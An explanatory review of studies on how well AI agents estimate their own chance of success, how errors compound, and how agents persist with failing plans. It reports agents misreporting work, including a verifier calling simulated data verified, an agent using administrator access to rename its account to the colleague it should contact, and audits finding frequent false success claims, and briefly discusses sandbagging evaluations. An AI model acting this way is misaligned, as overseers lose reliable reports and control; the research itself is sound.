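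Each model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line, so a model that had just written "90%" may have accepted partly to be consistent with it. The experiment shows that models act on estimates they have just had to state, but not that agents form such estimates without being asked.

### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real software project. Barkan and colleagues let the agent make up to 70 tool calls. After each one, they told it how many it had used and asked how likely it was to succeed with the rest. In the instructions, they warned the agent that the task might be impossible and said they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without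 reasoning.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o (May 2024), the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Each agent gave a final estimate after submitting its repair. This estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the one given after the first tool call in only four of the ten cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

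The Sonnet models' estimates show that an agent can get worse at distinguishing tasks it will solve from tasks it will fail, even as it learns more about each task. The agents quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made the two groups easier to tell apart. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, until the groups were harder to tell apart than at the start. Several Sonnet models distinguished them much better again when the researchers asked, after submission, whether the repair had worked. This suggests that the agents had useful information that their running estimates did not reflect.

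Barkan and colleagues see overconfidence as reassuring in one respect, because it would make a model worse at hiding its abilities by aiming for a mediocre test score. The model would need to predict which questions it could answer, and if it were overconfident, it would score below its target, perhaps by enough for evaluators to notice.

### One task seen from several points

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, drawing 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from November and December 2025. For each task, separate agents running on the same model as the working agent estimated its chance of success. They could read files and search the code but not run it. One agent saw the task before work started, and another read the working agent's trajectory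 at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth reviewed it after being told to look for bugs.

The ordinary reviewers predicted success for GPT-5.2-Codex 73% of the time on average, but it succeeded on 35% of tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points for every kind of estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

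| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 (0.62) | +77 (0.53) | +37 (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | +32 (0.53) | +65 (0.49) | +31 (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | +28 (0.51) | +58 (0.64) | +10 (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | +12 (0.53) | +45 (0.64) | −10 (0.52) |
| Ordinary review of the patch | +39 (0.58) | +55 (0.51) | +34 (0.55) |
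| Review that looks for bugs | +26 (0.55) | +40 (0.57) | +20 (0.64) |

Agents were overconfident on failed tasks more often than they were underconfident on successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Discrimination was close to chance throughout, but each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, too few to measure it precisely. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the ordinary review. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. These results are compatible with both pure guessing and a moderately useful ranking.

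For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. None of the individual differences was statistically significant. If there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would still all favor the same method a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence.

Kaddour and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a tidy patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that judged the task in advance put the chance of success at 45%, because the setting's correct internal name would be hard to find without an outside reference. The reviewer saw a neat patch with sound-looking logic and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

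A model's preference for its own work does not seem to explain the overconfidence. In a side experiment on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell during the work, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It happened in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but falling confidence was a poor predictor of failure. Claude's estimate dropped slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), so stopping runs when confidence fell would have ended successful ones too. Gemini's estimates became somewhat more informative, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point, though that figure is based on only 22 successes.

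### Reviewing a patch by looking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs, which exposed the missing field in the Open Library patch, reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for all three. The share of failed patches given an estimated chance of success of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. Reviewing a patch this way cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

A reviewer that lowers its average estimate may have found real problems or only become more pessimistic about every patch. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing the drop on good patches with the drop on bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Platt scaling can make such a nearly uniform reduction without a second review, and it produced better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search.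 But scaling needs a record of outcomes on similar tasks.

The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches than on good ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A reviewer finding real bugs would produce this pattern, and both models' AUROCs rose. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the result needs to be confirmed with a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

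Taking the lower of a model's two estimates, one made before the work and one from the ordinary review, improved calibration for GPT and Claude compared with the review alone. Taking the higher estimate worsened overconfidence but gave GPT its best AUROC for ranking successes above failures, 0.68.

Agreement between optimistic models adds little evidence because they tend to make the same mistake. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. Nearly all of the shared forecasts must have been predictions of success, because Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. When the models looked for bugs instead, they were more sceptical and agreed on only 44% of tasks, but still only 38% of those shared forecasts were correct.

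### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, while the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17% in Kaddour and colleagues'. The way the researchers obtained the estimates is a likelier cause than differences between the Claude models, because the same contrast appears outside the Claude family. GPT-5.1 did not become substantially less confident in the first experiment. In the second, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was released about a month after GPT-5.1, and from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro.

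| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The working agent, within its own conversation | A separate agent on the same model, which reads the trajectory |
| When | After every tool call | After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro |
| What the prompt stresses | Accurate estimates and the number of tool calls left | Whether the approach is sound, whether the agent has found the root cause and whether it shows signs of confusion |

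A working agent has reasoned its way into its current plan and can see its own earlier estimates, both of which could keep its confidence high. The observer, a separate agent, reads a record of unfinished work, and its prompt tells it to look for confusion, which a long trajectory on a hard task is likely to contain. The later estimates show the size of the prompt's effect. At the 75% mark, the observer gave Claude Opus 4.5 an average 17% chance of success, while the reviewer, which saw the finished patch but not the work that produced it, gave it 61%.

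The tasks may also matter, since more can go visibly wrong during a repair that covers several files. To separate these causes, the working agent and an outside observer would need to answer the same question about the same trajectories at the same points, which neither study had them do.

A well-calibrated agent would show neither trend. New information should raise its estimates on some tasks and lower them on others, but its average estimate across all tasks should equal its success rate at every point. If an agent succeeds on 27% of tasks, its average estimate should be 27% at the start, middle and end.

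### When final estimates are informative

The near-chance rankings on coding tasks do not hold for all agent work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026, which answered research questions by searching the web and gave a confidence score at every step. At the last step, the scores had an average AUROC of 0.85, far better than in any of the coding studies. The average was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 with 90% of the run complete.

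One run shows why the early scores were so uninformative: they reflected lines of search that the agent was about to abandon. The agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, then for both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence rose to 85% and, after two more steps, to 95%, and its answer was correct.

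Li and colleagues call this path switching. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence was almost uncorrelated with the outcome. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held when the researchers compared only tasks of similar difficulty.

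Agents may judge their final answers better in research than in coding because they can check an answer against the clues in the question, whereas a coding agent usually cannot see the tests used to grade its work. Consistent with this explanation, final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.89 on BrowseComp but 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert questions offer fewer clues to check against.

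Scoring an agent's estimates over a whole run can make its early estimates look better than they are. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a paper on training agents to be calibrated, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters put its chance of success at exactly 50% before its first step on all 64 tasks of one test. Those estimates could not distinguish between the tasks, yet the estimates pooled from all steps had an AUROC of 0.78. Successful and failed runs differ in length, so confidence that simply declines with each step can produce a good score even if the agent cannot predict the outcome.

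### Do newer models know their limits better?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest comparison over time, covering 15 models from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each agent attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where success means leaving a booking database in the correct state. After finishing, the agent reviewed its own conversation and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

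On GAIA, which tests research questions, calibration had clearly improved. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) was the only model that consistently underestimated its chance of success. On τ-bench, which includes tasks such as changing someone's flight, every model was severely overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement there.

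Newer models were better than older ones at giving higher confidence to the τ-bench tasks they succeeded at (discrimination), but most were still poor at it. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would improve if each agent declined the tasks it was least confident about. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than declining tasks at random, and their advantage was modest. On GAIA, most models gained something, even though discrimination there had not improved.

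Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty grading. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration was noticeably better on these verified tasks than on the full set, because an agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The same problem could inflate measured overconfidence on any coding benchmark whose tests reject correct solutions. However, 26 tasks are few for measuring how well an agent tells successes from failures.

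Better calibration also need not mean better self-knowledge, because overconfidence shrinks if a model gets better at its work and keeps making the same predictions. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) give an example in *Blind Spots*. They asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, then ran each task 32 times to measure how often the model succeeded. On the easier of two benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, was overconfident by 38 points, and Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training on such tasks, by 22. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the same year, was overconfident by 13.

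Adding these gaps to the success rates gives average predictions of roughly 86% for GLM-5.2, 80% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Tmax-9B. They actually succeeded about 73%, 42% and 55% of the time. The predictions span 9 points and the success rates span 31, so GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated mainly because it is better at the tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimates seem to reflect how hard the task looked more than what each model could do.

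That was not true of every task. On another task, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times out of 32, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. All three models also lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points.

The evidence is thinner for the strongest recent models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 after rebuilding a program from its compiled version and documentation, and compared these scores with the percentage of hidden tests each program passed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) both overrated their work by about 20 points on average. Their scores had little relationship to the results and were often near 80 even when the program did badly on the tests.

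In a second round, GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) consistently overrated itself, and several times gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

Opus 5 appears to be the first strong model to underestimate its coding, but its programs passed about 97% of the tests on average. With results that high, a model that gave itself 86 every time would also underestimate itself on average, even though its guesses would not distinguish its better programs from its worse ones. On the hardest task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, both models detected that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70 for programs that passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests.

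These figures come from preliminary studies with different prompts, and the question "How well did you do?" does not specify that an agent's score should match a test result. The figures are also estimates of quality rather than of the probability of success. The main experiments in *AgentTime* cover two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both September 2026), but they measure how well agents keep track of time rather than how well they judge their work.

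Across these studies, recent models, particularly Claude models, overestimate their average chance of success less than older ones do, partly because they succeed more often. But there is much less evidence that they have become better at recognising which of their own attempts will fail.

### What a stated probability can show

Overconfidence is a robust result in coding, since it appears in several model families, whether the working agent or another agent makes the estimate. But on the same 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate ranged from 10 points too low to 37 points too high, depending on when the researchers asked, what the estimating agent could see and how they worded the question. A figure such as "34 points overconfident" therefore describes the model under one way of questioning, and is a poor guide to how overconfident it will be under a different prompt.

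Asking agents is still a reasonable method. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because people who use commercial models through ordinary interfaces usually cannot see the probability the model assigns to each word, and training a separate predictor requires labelled examples. Asking is also often the most accurate option. Li and colleagues had access to the word probabilities of all five models, but the stated scores predicted the final outcome better than those probabilities on every question set.

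They also compared stated confidence with agreement among eight runs of the same task. Stated confidence was the better signal on both sets of web-search questions, but a measure of agreement was better on Humanity's Last Exam for both models they compared. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* had found agreement better on its own 100 questions, so the best signal seems to depend on the task.

Asking agents about their chances of success may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. Barkan and colleagues' coding agents had to stop after every tool call and judge their progress, with accurate judgement as the goal, whereas an agent in ordinary use simply tries to complete its task. Regular questions might make an agent notice problems it would otherwise miss, or might commit it to a view it has already expressed. The direction of any such effect is unknown, so these experiments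 cannot establish how confident an agent is when nobody asks.

These experiments also don't show how agents compare with people. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline for their coding tasks because it would have been too expensive. Human programmers given the same tasks might be overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study that found models about as good as people, or better, at predicting their own performance on trivia and on interpreting drawings.

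The most important gap in these experiments is that none measured whether agents with higher estimates of success ran fewer tests, kept a bad plan for longer or missed an early mistake. The contract experiment links stated confidence only to the decision to take on a short task or not. To learn how confidence affects the work itself, researchers have to give an agent a task in which something has already gone wrong and watch what it does.

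## Experiments on early mistakes and plans kept too long

Researchers can plant a mistake to see how a model carries on after it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that consists only of adding up numbers. Other researchers gave models a failing investment or a half-finished goal, or traced errors through the records of completed runs. None of these researchers asked the models how confident they were, so the results don't show whether overconfidence or something else produced the behaviour.

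### Mistakes planted in a running total

A long task can fail because the agent chose the wrong steps, didn't know how to do one of them, or made a mistake while carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution mistakes by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was a series of these words, given one per turn. In each turn the model looked up the word's number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

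Accuracy per turn measures only new mistakes. Suppose the total is 40, the next word is worth −15, and the model wrongly answers 35. If the following word is worth 10 and the model answers 45, that turn counts as correct because the model added 10 to its own previous total.

The first experiments tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on, so a fixed error rate does not describe these models.

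The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the invented answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which must be an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this additional drop is the self-conditioning effect.

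Larger models were better at handling long tasks but not at handling errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record up to then had no errors, but all three got worse as the planted errors increased. The researchers suggest this happens because much of a language model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. If so, the effect is a by-product of the ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt.

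This explanation doesn't depend on whether the model believes its plan is working. A model could grow less confident with every turn and still make more mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how errors can multiply without overconfidence, although an agent that judged its chance of success by its early accuracy would end up overconfident.

### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they ran with "thinking" on, a mode in which they reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get tasks right rather than to continue a text plausibly. Another is that the software drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. The models' reasoning did not refer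 back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

Ordinary models told to reason step by step still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. At first the planted answers contradicted the reasoning printed beside them, which could have confused the models. But the effect remained when the researchers used a program to generate reasoning that matched the answers.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models failed beyond about six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions. Agents that reason before acting may therefore suffer much less from self-conditioning than the first models in the experiment. But the direct test of this covered only one family of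 thinking models on very simple turns, and an agent's record contains plans and notes that it can't ignore as easily as an old total.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up all the numbers again. With step-by-step reasoning, the Gemma 3 models were more accurate at first, but the checks filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, because they reasoned more than the problem required and often failed at the check, sometimes making arithmetic errors as they recalculated.

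Checking a running total takes the same kind of work as computing it, but more of it. Over 100 turns, a model that recalculated the total from scratch each time would add 5,050 numbers instead of 100. The prompt made each check take more work without ensuring that it caught many errors. A calculator would have been a much better check.

Removing older turns from the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer they kept, the better it did. This works here because each new total depends only on the last total, the dictionary and the next word. A coding agent that forgot all but its last few steps might lose track of why it had changed a file. Removing turns also shortens the context, so this trial alone can't show how much of the gain came from hiding earlier mistakes.

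Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning had occurred in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA. The failures they counted included agents misjudging their progress based on their own earlier output, which is close to overconfidence. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running totals because nobody had planted the errors, and a hard task can cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

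### Investing in a failing division

Keeping a bad plan is a different problem from making new mistakes, and psychologists have studied it in people for half a century. In a classic 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, participants learned how one of a company's two divisions had performed after receiving research money, then divided a second sum between the two. They gave the most to a failing division when they had made the first investment themselves, a pattern called escalation of commitment.

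In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted the task for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and ran 6,500 trials in four studies. The table shows what the model did when the original investment had gone badly.

| Model's situation | Trials | Response to the failing division |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen the division itself | 500 | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million on average |
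| It had inherited a predecessor's choice | 500 | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million on average |
| It advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest | 500 | Never supported the plan |
| One copy decided, and another advised it | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two copies decided together as peers | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| It played an executive whose career and money depended on the division | 2,000 | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

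Acting alone, o4-mini gave a division about $14 million after a good outcome and about $5 million after a bad one. It gave the failing division slightly less when it was responsible for the first investment than when someone else had made it, whereas people tend to give more. When the model was responsible, the prompt even stated that its job depended on sound judgement.

The advisory study is harder to interpret as a whole. The model approved a proposed move away from the original division in 86% of trials after a good outcome, but in only 13% after a bad one. Barkett and colleagues describe the 86% as support for the move and the 13% as support for escalation, so it isn't clear what the model recommended. A clearer result is that the model refused to endorse reinvestment in a failing division in all 500 trials.

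The paper's figures are inconsistent, so without a reanalysis, the gap between 46% and 99% is not a reliable measure of the effect of peer discussion. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, the same digits as the escalation rates, and 0.487 across both groups. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would have a combined average of about 0.73. The result for pairs would be alarming if it held up, because people often add a second agent in the hope that it will catch the first one's errors.

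The last study added personal and professional pressures to the scenario. The model played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to it, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave the failing division at least 60% of the money in 97% of trials. Barkett and colleagues compared its choices with an even split but did not run the same decision without these pressures, so their effect is unknown.

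Overconfidence is only one explanation for that 69%. The model may have expected the division to recover, or it may have expected failure but treated 20 years of support as a reason to continue. It may also have been acting as its character would, since the character had a financial interest in the division. Asking the model to forecast each division's earnings before it allocated the money would help separate these explanations. An overly optimistic forecast would suggest overconfidence, while a pessimistic forecast followed by a large investment would suggest one of the others.

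### When to abandon a half-full net

A game developed to study the same tendency in people allows persistence to be measured more precisely. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave a text version to five models. The player fills fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each round offers some quantity of each animal, and the player chooses one kind to take. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, but taking a different kind empties it first. A full net earns a point. The quantities offered change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump, so it can be better to abandon a half-full net.

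For example, a net that holds 33 might contain 15 crabs when the crab offer drops to 2 a round and the fish offer rises to 11. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crabs takes nine more rounds, while starting again with fish takes three.

The researchers calculated an indifference point for each player, which is how much better abandoning the net had to be before the player was as likely to abandon it as to continue. For a perfect player it would be zero. A positive value means the player holds on too long, and a negative value means it gives up too soon.

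| Player | Average indifference point | Average number of nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it almost never switched animals. It kept to one animal for all 300 rounds in 30 of its 40 games, and switched once in each of the other ten. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to behave like a person, gave up on its animals too readily. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, but Qwen chose worse replacements when it switched and so filled fewer nets. Gemini matched people on all the measures, though Molinaro and colleagues note that its training data may have included the published human results.

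These differences are reason not to assume that models share the human sunk-cost bias, or that they all lack it. They are weak evidence about overconfidence, because the game displays every current offer and success depends more on reading the numbers than on the player's skill. A model that held on might have been too hopeful about future offers, or it might just have repeated its last move.

The study's main experiment suggests that agents may simply repeat earlier choices. The player chooses a potion to brew, tries a sequence of ingredients and sees a full or an empty flask. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, while GPT-5.4, playing through the same kind of website, did so 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat its ingredients whether or not they had worked. In at least half of its games, its success rate during the learning phase was zero or close to it.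 A hidden error can't explain this persistence, because an empty flask clearly shows that the attempt failed.

### How errors spread through research

Studies of complete trajectories give researchers less control over what goes wrong than experiments with planted errors or simple games, but they show errors in the work agents actually do. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six systems that search the web and write reports, including products from Google and OpenAI. They divided each trajectory into claims and planned actions. They then checked the claims against the documents the agent had retrieved, and the actions against the user's request and the agent's earlier findings.

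They then linked the errors in a graph, drawing an arrow from an earlier error to a later one if the later one appears to depend on it. Suppose an agent writes, without evidence, that a company opened in 1998, and then searches for news of its 25th anniversary in 2023. The invented date is a source error and the search is its descendant. The researchers linked claims using a language model that judges whether one statement follows from another. A link suggests that one error led to the other but doesn't prove it, because a single misconception in the agent's model could produce both claims independently.

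In the Google and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of source errors came in the first third of the run. This is close to what we would expect even if early mistakes were no more infectious than later ones, because they have more later steps to affect. If errors fell evenly across a run and any error was equally likely to feed any later one, both errors in a linked pair would fall after the first third with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. In the other 56% or so of pairs, the source error would fall in the first third. An early check is still more useful than a late one, because more of the work depends on what it examines.

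By contrast, the open-source system in the comparison, from the software company Salesforce, made more than 40% of its errors in the last third. Plans also rarely relied on something the system had invented earlier, with only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions doing so in the five systems whose planning was visible. Zhan and colleagues chose questions on which two other research agents had performed badly, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

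The agents also relied heavily on what they found first and used far less of what they retrieved later in a run. They tended to neglect more of the relevant evidence even when the quality of the retrieved documents improved. This could be because they were already sure of their answers or because they struggled to use a long context.

One result comes closer to showing overconfidence. The test included 25 questions that the researchers had altered so that no answer existed. Google's system did not recognise any of them as unanswerable in either of two attempts, and OpenAI's recognised seven. Qwen's recognised 18 and Salesforce's 20, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable questions correctly, so their caution was not good judgement either. The experiment can't show whether a system that answered an impossible question was confident in its answer, or had low confidence in it and gave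 it because the user asked for one.

### Evidence that nobody used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of question-answering agents, to find when each failure could have been caught. They recorded where the error entered, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, and what the agents did next. In the 88 runs from their main source, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and in the median run another 67% of the trajectory passed before it surfaced as a failure.

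The error most often began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, which happened in 42% of runs. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact, a result or a placeholder that nobody replaced. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

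Overconfidence is a more likely explanation for the 19 runs in which the agent acknowledged the evidence than for the 41 in which it didn't mention the evidence and may have overlooked it. But even an agent that acknowledges a problem and carries on may not be confident in its plan. It may give the plan a low chance of success but have no better idea, or it may fail to act on what it has just stated, like the model that reported a wall and then walked into it.

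An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of these runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the failure, so the agents fell into a variation of the same loop. Wang and colleagues judged that rewinding the agents to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or instruction again.

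These figures come only from failed runs. If an agent had noticed its error and repaired it, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The study therefore describes how failures unfold, but it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence or how often their repairs work.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model, Claude, annotated the trajectories, and no human annotators checked a sample of its work. Some runs already had human labels for the decisive step, the mistake that settled the outcome. In 59% of those runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it. When the two differed, Claude's label was usually earlier, which makes sense because Claude was labeling the first deviation.

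In 25 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, one of the agent teams, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. This finding did not depend on the annotations, and it means that those answers are not evidence of an agent's overconfidence.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports that agents tested on ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. Part of that gap may exist because recovering from an error takes more skill than recognising one.

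The result seems to conflict with the patch reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, in which models showed no general preference for their own work. But those reviewers were fresh agents that had not written the patch. If both results hold, the difficulty may come from having made the error in the same conversation rather than from running on the same model as the agent that made it. A separate reviewer would then help even if it ran on the same model, though it could still be overconfident, as those reviewers were.

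Li and Cai also measured how often one small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from its own errors without help. They used a stronger model to find the errors in each run and judge whether Qwen3-8B later corrected them. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 96% of runs contained an error. The model later corrected 17% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 3% of the runs that had any. On BFCL-v3, a set of tasks that require several rounds of tool calls, 79% of runs contained an error, and the model corrected 19% of its wrong steps. These low recovery rates don't measure overconfidence, because an agent can notice a mistake and still fail to correct it. An 8-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

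### Waiting for a reply that could not come

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent spent most of its time acting on a single unchecked belief. The task came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then wrote a message addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the 22-minute run ended, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

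No error message would have appeared, because the chat had delivered the message exactly as the agent had sent it. But Wang and colleagues identify two observations in which the evidence was on the screen, and checking the recipient's name would have taken one turn out of 81. Even without that check, a long silence should have made the agent less sure that it had asked the right person and given it a reason to contact someone else.

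This run shows more of what the agent believed than most of the experiments do, because the agent kept stating that it was waiting for Alex. If it meant this, it was acting on a false belief that it never tested. But given the changed account name, it may have settled for appearing to have asked Alex. Nobody asked the agent how likely a reply was. An estimate of 90% after 80 silent turns would have been clear evidence of overconfidence, while 5% would have shown that it had no idea what else to do.

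Similar beliefs cause trouble in longer simulations. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from the company Andon Labs, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The individual decisions are simple, but Wang and colleagues note that every model in the original evaluation had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. An agent that misreads a delivery date may plan its sales around stock that has not arrived, and every later decision can be sensible given that belief. To establish overconfidence, an experimenter would have to ask the agent how sure it was that the stock had arrived, and compare its answers over many deliveries with what was in the storeroom.

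## Audits of benchmark runs: what agents report and what they did

Researchers rarely ask an agent how confident it is during a benchmark run, but the agent almost always ends the run with a report on its work. Audits have compared these reports with the records of thousands of runs and found that false reports of success are common. It is harder to tell whether the false reports also show overconfidence.

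### Claims that the database contradicts

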